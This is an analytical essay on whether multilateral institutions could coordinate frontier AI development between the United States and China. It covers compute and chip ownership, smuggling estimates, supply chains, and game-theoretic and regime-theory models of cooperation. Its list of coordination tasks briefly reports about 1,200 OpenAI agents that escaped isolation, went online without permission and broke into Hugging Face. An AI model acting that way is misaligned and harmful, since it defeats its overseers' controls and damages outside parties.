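# Can multilateral institutions coordinate compute-intensive AI development among great powers?

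## What would coordinating AI development involve?

Companies use very large amounts of compute to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute means both the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on and the amount of calculation they perform. A few US firms hold most of it and Chinese firms hold a smaller share, so the United States and China are the great powers in this field. Under proposals to coordinate AI development, these and other states would accept common rules on how they build and use such systems. The rules could be as light as a shared log of accidents or as heavy as a limit on the size of models anyone may train, and the odds of agreement differ greatly between the two.

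### How compute becomes a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's development and use into design, training, enhancement and deployment. In design, engineers choose the network's size and structure and the data it will learn from. During training, the network makes predictions about that data, much of it text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Enhancement adds further rounds of training, for instance on human ratings of the model's answers. In deployment, the developer runs many copies of the finished model for its users. Producing each answer also takes computation, which engineers call inference.

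Training takes so much compute because the number of operations grows with both the number of weights and the amount of data, and developers have kept increasing both, since performance improves fairly predictably when they do. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The largest known training run listed by the research group Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a reference, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, so a single H100 at that speed would need some 16,000 years. Real runs are well below the rated speed, and Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% of it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At a third of the rated speed, 200,000 H100s would take about three months. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

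The final training run of a released model accounts for only a small part of what a developer spends on research. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about a tenth went to the final runs of models it released. They estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Three companies is a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars, but if the pattern is general, an agreement that counted only final runs would miss most research spending.

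Running trained models (inference) also uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total rated speed) in the two years to the end of 2025, and that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers now widely use extra compute when a model is answering to get better answers. Capability therefore depends on both the compute used to train a model and the compute available to run it.

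AI systems have also begun to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% that August. If such systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies now employ. Each generation of systems would then build a better one. From limited historical data, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation,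 if there were no other bottlenecks.

Compute itself might be an obstacle to coordination, because both human and automated researchers need it for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024, and they give opposite answers on whether extra research labour can stand in for compute. In the baseline model, it largely can. In the model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves little without more compute to match. Compute is valuable in either case, whether to run automated researchers or to run the experiments that researchers depend on. A lead in compute may therefore become a lead in the speed of research, which would make a state slower to give it up in an agreement.

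### What counts as a multilateral institution

A multilateral institution is a set of rules, with or without an organisation, that three or more states accept as applying to all of them. *Multilateralism*, a 1992 work by the political scientist Ruggie, objected to definitions based only on the number of members. Nazi Germany's trade agreements of the 1930s tied in many states, but Berlin set quantities and prices separately for each partner, so the system would have remained bilateral even if it had covered the globe. Under the postwar trade rules, by contrast, a tariff cut that one member offered to another went to every member. By Ruggie's standard, neither an AI deal between Washington and Beijing alone nor a series of separate chip agreements, each on its own terms, would be multilateral, though a wider institution might grow out of a Washington-Beijing deal.

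Such institutions come in three forms, which states often combine:

- A treaty is a text that binds its parties in international law, like the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- An organisation has staff, a budget and a continuing job, like the International Atomic Energy Agency with its inspectors.
- An informal forum is a meeting or series of meetings whose results bind nobody. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, twenty-eight countries agreed to commission a scientific report.

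Governments have been gradually moving towards looser forms of cooperation. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes a growing number of ad hoc networks alongside the formal bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts the same for AI, arguing that treaties take too long to negotiate and ratify and will be out of reach on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

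### Five tasks, from cheap to costly

The tasks such an institution might take on matter more than its form. Five cover most of what people mean by coordination, and they are ordered roughly by how much a state has to give up, starting with the least.

1. Sharing information about incidents means telling other states when an AI system does harm or escapes its controls. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, working on security tests that each was supposed to do in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state that reports such a thing gives up some secrecy: rivals learn what the system can do and which defences failed.
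2. Common testing standards are agreed methods for checking what a model can do and how safely it behaves, ideally with each state accepting the others' results. A state gives up the freedom to write rules that suit its own companies.
3. Sharing access and benefits means giving states without frontier AI the use of models or chips, or a part of the income. The giver loses money, some of its exclusive advantage, and some say over where the technology ends up.
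4. Joint development puts the compute, researchers and money of several states into one project. Each member gives up technical secrets and the power to decide alone what the project builds and who may use it.
5. Limits or pauses on development cap the size of training runs, or stop some kinds of work altogether. A state gives up the chance to get ahead or stay ahead. It must also let outsiders look closely enough to confirm that it has done so, and if a rival cheats it may never recover the lost ground.

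At the scale that would affect the frontier, each task generally requires more than the one before. The order can change at smaller scales: a small joint laboratory for medical AI would cost its members less than a generous programme of free access.

### Three games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show why the tasks differ in kind as well as in cost. The tables below use the rankings from Aggarwal and Dupont's textbook chapter, *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, but replace its examples with AI. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the United States' number comes first.

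Take testing standards. Suppose that each government has its own format for safety tests, that its companies already use it, and that both governments would gain from having a single one. This is a coordination game:

| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **US uses format B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The two will quarrel over whose format wins, and the quarrel can sink the deal. Once they settle on one, though, neither gains by leaving it, so nobody has to police the agreement. (That holds for the format only. If failing the test meant that a company could not release its model, the standard would work as a limit, with a limit's problems.)

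Limits on training, by contrast, can be seen as an assurance game, or stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave and shoot a hare alone, which is a worse but certain meal.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will hold back or race depending on what it expects the other to do. The obstacle to restraint is therefore each state's doubt that the other will hold back.

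In the prisoner's dilemma the temptation is stronger:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here racing pays whatever the other side does. Both states race and both end up worse off than if they had held back, and a promise changes nothing because each would gain by breaking it. (The table shows a single round; states that deal with each other for years have further reasons to keep their word.)

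The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, which depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values sole leadership in AI at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and losing control of its own systems at 0. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10%, racing alone is worth 9 and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, racing alone is worth 5, so it prefers mutual restraint and faces a stag hunt. With these made-up values, the preference switches at 40%.

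Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt. They say that anyone who believes such a system would bring decisive military superiority should also believe that building it invites a pre-emptive attack and that losing control of it would be ruinous. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be greater than one in two, so an agreement needs more trust when states see less danger in racing.

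They also describe how a state that takes the danger seriously might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would go ahead because the second risk is larger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, is more pessimistic in general. It argues that states are in a prisoner's dilemma with no third party to enforce cooperation, and that the benefits of AI are too great for anyone to give up.

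What states do depends less on the danger itself than on what their leaders believe about it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that thinks this way has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, so it prefers to race whatever its rivals do. Researchers are more worried, though far from unanimous. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Coordination also requires more than one great power to be worried. If Washington prefers to race regardless and Beijing would hold back only if Washington did too, both will race.

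Ruggie finds that states have used multilateral institutions mostly to define property rights and manage coordination problems, and least often to address collaboration problems, in which each side is tempted to cheat. Martin's *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (1992) argues on theoretical grounds that multilateral rules can solve coordination problems efficiently but are poorly suited to collaboration problems. This is encouraging for common testing standards but discouraging for limits, unless both great powers come to see limits as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

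### What "can coordinate" means

An institution can coordinate a given task if the great powers join it, change their behaviour because of it, and stay even when membership puts them at a disadvantage. Signing an agreement is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Middle powers, which have some economic or diplomatic weight but little frontier compute, can write excellent rules that don't affect most frontier development. Great powers may join without changing their plans, for example if a standard only describes what their companies already do. Whether they will stay is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because the evidence comes only when a member sees an advantage in leaving, such as when its newest model is ahead and a limit forbids the next training run. An institution may also be able to coordinate some tasks but not others. The same two governments might keep up an incident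 hotline for decades but abandon a cap on training within a year.

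## Who controls the computing power?

An agreement on frontier AI would have to bind whoever holds the chips. China has a much smaller share of them than the United States, but the size of the gap depends on whether one counts the chips in China, the chips Chinese companies own, or all the chips those companies can use.

| What the estimate counts | When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
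| Publicly known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| New AI compute, by destination | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips, by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Compute within reach, including smuggled and rented chips | April 2026 | no estimate | about 14% |

### Location and ownership

The 72% and 10% figures come mainly from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines global trade data with data on domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The gap seems to be widening. According to Epoch AI's yearly figures, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

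To count chips by owner, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had supplied, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. It found that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, and all but Meta rent out computing power. Their share nearly equals the share located in the United States by coincidence, since the five keep some chips abroad and other American companies own some of the chips in the country.

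Two omissions may explain most of the gap between the 5% of compute that Chinese companies own and the 10% that went to China. The 5% excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data only later, according to its *Changelog* (2026). By the group's median estimate, these chips account for another 3% of the world total. The 5% also excludes chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, which account for perhaps 1%. Including both raises the ownership figure to about 9%. The customs count may already include some of the smuggled chips, because Chinese customs record part of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

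China's total excludes chips that its companies rent abroad, whether chips are counted by location or by ownership. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysian by location and as the cloud company's by ownership, even if a Chinese developer is using it to train models.

Many articles still quote shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Those numbers describe the clusters (groups of linked chips) that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025. They come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses public information on more than 500 systems. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so a count from that May misses most of today's chips, as well as any that had not been reported. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The drop from 15% to 10% is poor evidence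 of a Chinese decline because the two figures come from different methods.

### How much compute can China use?

Nobody outside China knows how many chips have been smuggled into the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted on the way to legitimate buyers, then scales up the sum to account for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each might sell, which gives about 700,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China, and at the top of the range more than half.

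The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two sets of allegations, one about servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and one about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for roughly 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could list. The estimate would therefore change a lot if either turned out to be mistaken, or if investigators found a third of that size.

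Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis by Aqib Zakaria for a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to include them. Zakaria's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- about 1.03 million in rented capacity abroad
- 0.90 million in Chinese-made chips
- 0.46 million in legal imports
- 0.45 million in smuggled chips

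In a companion piece, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute that China's AI industry would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match gives the figure only limited support, because Corvino describes this second method as less precise and more reliant on guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten.

In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that China rents roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of its compute and a third of what it could use for frontier training. That implies a total near 6 million, twice the April figure. Some of the increase is real growth and some comes from a new estimation model. The rest of the world was also adding chips quickly.

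The rented chips probably matter out of proportion to their number, because recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, said that frontier training still relies largely on foreign chips reached through offshore partners. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) offers a best guess that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. Before this evidence appeared, ChinaTalk had doubted in April that rented chips could be used for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for all but small rentals of this kind, so this part of China's supply may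 shrink.

On the other hand, China's share of the world's capacity to run models may be somewhat higher than its share of compute measured in H100-equivalents, because that unit is based on rated speed, which matters most in training. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

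### From design to data centre

Few firms can do any one of the steps needed to build a working AI data centre, and no country has leading firms in all of them. Nvidia dominates chip design, with AMD as a smaller rival. Google designs chips for its own data centres with help from Broadcom, and Amazon does the same with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. Huawei is the main designer in China.

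A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern in ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines and has restricted their export to China, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates Nvidia's processors. It also does much of the packaging, which puts the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base so that data moves between them fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply such memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025.

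Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most AI servers, Tom's Hardware reports. The servers go to data centres owned by the hyperscalers or by newer companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. The computing capacity of the largest of these sites has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

The American lead in computing power depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which gives those governments a say in any scheme that works by controlling chips. The United States has built its export controls, and the supply-chain coalition Pax Silica, around the few steps in chipmaking that these companies carry out. China is strongest earlier in the supply chain, where it controls many of the raw materials for chips.

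China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home, and Huawei's output is a fair guide to its progress. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so their combined computing power will equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A shortage of memory limits production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, mostly from the manufacturer CXMT, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

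The forecast holds even under fairly generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. By then, processors are becoming a tighter constraint than memory. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects that until at least 2030 it will fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. These comparisons assume that Nvidia's output grows roughly fourfold between 2026 and 2028 and that the US controls stay in place. If the Chinese government doubts either assumption, it will have less reason to accept a deal that fixes today's ratio.

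### Compute and capability

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that they trail by about 6.5 months. The institute estimates that US developers have about 16 times as much training compute, which alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. China's embassy has disputed the American accusation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this with US models, calling it entirely unfounded.

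The gap between American and Chinese models varies considerably by measure, which a single figure in months doesn't show. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026. But a joint US-UK assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, found it well behind the latest US models in cyber capabilities. The gap may therefore be widest in the dangerous skills that governments would most want an agreement to cover.

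Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can bring a developer close to the leader but not past it. If US companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies could catch up with the last release but would then need to use their own compute to advance further.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, while the leading US companies mostly keep theirs private. Publishing therefore helps other countries catch up with China more than it helps China catch up with the United States. It also gives capable models to states that might never join an agreement, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The practice may not last. The Asia Society cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models.

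ChinaTalk points out that even a copied model needs chips to run. A country whose best model is six months behind might be much further behind in how many copies it can run. The gap in copies would matter more as AI systems take over AI research.

### Companies and governments

Companies own most of this compute and decide how to use it. Even the Chinese share in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* refers to companies based in China, not the Chinese state.

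AI developers often don't own the computing power they use. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. Anthropic alone used about as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, excluding smuggled chips.

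Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest serves smaller developers, other cloud customers and systems such as those that select adverts and recommend videos. A limit on only these five would leave out most of the world's chips, and control of chips can change quickly. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

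Governments mostly intervene in cross-border sales and leases of chips. ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce Department returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia without acting on them. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern. China restricted imports of H20 chips when Washington allowed their sale again in July 2025. Companies still mainly decide which models to train and how large to make them. To keep a promise about training, Washington would need legal power over five hyperscalers and a few developers, all of which would lose business under a strict limit.

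## When do rival states keep agreements that nobody can enforce?

No authority can compel governments the way a government can compel the companies on its territory. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common ruler rather than disorder. A treaty between rivals therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do if it cheats. Most of the theory about when this happens comes from research in the 1980s and 1990s on trade, money, arms control and the environment.

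Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so no state has to change its policy. States cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another, which is necessary only when their interests at least partly conflict. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation.

### The repeated game

Rival states usually deal with each other for years, and repetition can remove the incentive to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. The standard model gives each state one of four payoffs per round:

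- T, the temptation, if it cheats while the other cooperates
- R, the reward, if both cooperate
- P, the punishment, if both cheat
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it cooperates while the other cheats

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. The model also includes a discount factor, d, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower when leaders are impatient or think the relationship may end. If a government cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 10% chance that the two states will no longer be dealing with each other by then, its d is 0.9.

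Suppose both states cooperate until the other cheats, and never cooperate again after that. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, or R/(1−d) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R/(1−d) ≥ T + dP/(1−d)

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

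With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At d = 0.9 the agreement holds, because keeping it is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

This assumes that the victim notices the cheating at once and retaliates in the next round. Often it won't. If L is the number of rounds in which the cheat collects T before the other side responds, the condition becomes

d^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The table shows what cheating is worth at d = 0.9 for a modest and a large temptation. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in every row.

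| Rounds before the victim responds (L) | d^L | Cheating is worth, if T = 5 | Cheating is worth, if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 17.6 | 46.1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 99.0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 109.1 |

With the modest temptation, the agreement can survive up to six rounds of undetected cheating. With the large one, the right-hand side rises to about 0.895 and the agreement can survive only one round. If a round is a year, inspectors who need two years to spot a violation are fast enough when the temptation is modest but too slow when it is large.

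S doesn't appear in the condition because neither side expects the other to cheat while the agreement holds, but it matters a great deal to a state that is unsure about its rival. With the modest temptation, suppose the rival either follows the same rule or always cheats. If S is 0, a state should try cooperating if it sees at least about a 6% chance that the rival is honest, because the loss from one bad round is small compared with years of mutual gain. If S is −20, the chance must be at least 57%. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) likewise finds that cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. He adds that military technology affects the prospects for cooperation. Where defence is easier than attack, and others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, a state can protect itself against a cheat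 without alarming an honest partner.

In theory, a known end date undermines cooperation. Both sides would cheat in the last round, since no retaliation can follow, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Keohane doubts that real governments reason this way, and cites the political scientist Russell Hardin in support. He puts more weight on the findings of Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments between strategies for this game. A strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, did well against a wide range of opponents. Its success depends on retaliation, because opponents gain by cheating a player who never retaliates.

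### What institutions add

The model leaves out how states find each other, agree on terms and learn what the other has done. Keohane approaches these problems through an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, and illustrates it with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. Stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000, while drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead without a court. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of them. Keohane concludes that states will miss agreements that would benefit everyone, and that they set up regimes (his term for agreed principles, rules and procedures, with or without an organisation) to provide some of these conditions.

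Information matters most. Keohane borrows a second example from economics, the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car and owners of good ones stop selling. Governments likewise discount promises from a partner whose intentions they can't check. A state with open decision-making therefore has an advantage in making agreements, even if its officials complain about leaks. Regimes help by setting a common standard for judging behaviour and by giving all members roughly the same information. In the repeated game, this shortens L. Sharing information can be risky where security is at stake, since inspectors may see things that a military needs to hide, a recurring problem in arms control.

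Regimes also make bargaining cheaper. Members have a regular place to meet, a staff that can broker compromises and a set of general rules that they needn't renegotiate for every new question. (Cheaper is not always better. Keohane notes that with three or more parties and no bargaining costs at all, coalitions might form and dissolve endlessly, because someone can always offer one of the members a better deal.)

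Linking issues makes cheating less attractive. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. On that issue alone it would gain by breaking the trade rules, but it also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, so it may comply. In the repeated game, with the large temptation and two rounds of unseen cheating, cheating was worth 46 and keeping the agreement 30. Suppose the same two states also have two agreements with the modest temptation, where cheating comes to light after one round, and that cheating on any of the three ends them all. Cheating is then worth at most about 77, and keeping all three agreements is worth 90. But with linkage, a quarrel over one issue may also end cooperation on the others.

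Reputation works in a similar way, except that the penalty comes from future partners rather than on other issues. A government known for breaking its word will get worse terms later or no agreement at all. Keohane considers this a better safeguard than fear of setting a bad precedent, because a bad reputation hurts the government that cheated, while a bad precedent hurts everyone. Reputation also partly makes up for weak retaliation. By 1984, members of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without success. Retaliating also hurts the state that does it, so each victim would rather leave it to somebody else.

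Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argue that reciprocity among many states requires them to be able to identify a cheat, retaliate against it alone, and have enough reason to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, the threat of retaliation is weak, however much the states value the future. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the introduction to the collection that their essay concludes, Oye (1985) treats the number of players as a basic influence on cooperation, alongside the payoffs and the weight that states give to the future.

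Keohane's most optimistic claim is that regimes are easier to keep than to create. Creating one usually takes a dominant state or a sudden crisis, such as the oil shock that led consumer countries to found the International Energy Agency. Once a regime exists, officials know each other and share information, and governments that dislike some of the rules still prefer them to starting again. Keohane compares this with the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cartels, in which companies can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there.

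### Leaders, small groups and free riders

Hegemonic stability theory gives less reason to expect cooperation among equals. It holds that an open and orderly world economy needs a hegemon, a state strong enough to set up the rules and bear much of their cost. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger developed the idea to explain the depression of the 1930s, when Britain was no longer able to play this role and the United States was unwilling to. A review from the Independent Institute quotes his lesson from the period: "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer". The stabiliser keeps its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, lends abroad during slumps and rescues banks in a panic. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), however, Kindleberger attributes the better outcome after the Second World War to American leadership, advances in economics, or both.

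Kindleberger's hegemon provides a service, but the political scientist Robert Gilpin paid more attention to power. He argued that the dominant state makes rules that suit it and gets others to accept them, and that the order becomes fragile as rivals grow. Keohane offers some support for this harsher view. During and after the Second World War, the United States controlled the size of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans.

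In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out that hegemonic stability theory assumes that order is a public good, which nobody can be kept from enjoying, and that states can't provide it together. The second assumption is doubtful, because a small group may be able to do what one state can't. Suppose twenty equal-sized states can each pay 10 towards patrols against piracy, and each contribution brings a benefit of 3 to every state, including those that pay nothing. A state that paid alone would lose 7, but if four states paid, each would get 12 in return for its 10.

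| States that contribute | Each contributor's net gain | Each non-contributor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

The smallest group that gains by contributing, even if the other sixteen states never do, has four members. A hegemon is the special case in which the smallest group has one member. If one state were large enough to receive a fifth of the benefits, its contribution of 10 would return 12, and it would contribute without any help. If its share then fell to 15%, its return would fall to 9 and it would stop, unless a second state of the same size also contributed, in which case each would get back 18. In this example, the order needs two supporters instead of one after the hegemon declines.

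Members of a small group can also watch each other more easily. Keohane compares the leading economies of his time to an industry with a few large companies, each of which can see and respond to what the others do. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* agrees that a handful of great powers can stabilise the system together, but argues that they need an institution to overcome distrust, poor information and broken promises. The group must also contain the right states. Keohane observes that schemes for sharing research fail without the strong countries, while the keenest to join may be weak countries with much to gain and little to give.

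The table also shows why a group may stay small. With four contributors, none wants to leave, because the other three would then lose by continuing and would stop too. With five, any one of them can leave and raise its gain from 5 to 12 while the other four continue. The treaty therefore settles at four members, who gain 2 each, although universal membership would bring each state 50. All the states together gain 200 out of a possible 1,000. Using two more general models, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly concludes that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty adds little to what they would have done anyway.

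The threat to punish must also be believable. In the repeated game, the victim threatens never to cooperate again. But once a state has cheated, carrying out this threat leaves each side with 10, when both could have 30 by starting afresh. A state that expects to be forgiven will therefore not be deterred from cheating. For this reason, Barrett counts in one of his models only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate. Such a punishment can exist between two states. With T = 5 and S = 0 again, suppose the cheat makes amends by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The cheat ends up with 29.3, less than the 30 it would have got by not cheating, and the victim gets 32, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. This is harder to arrange with many states, because those that punish a single cheat may hurt themselves more than they hurt it.

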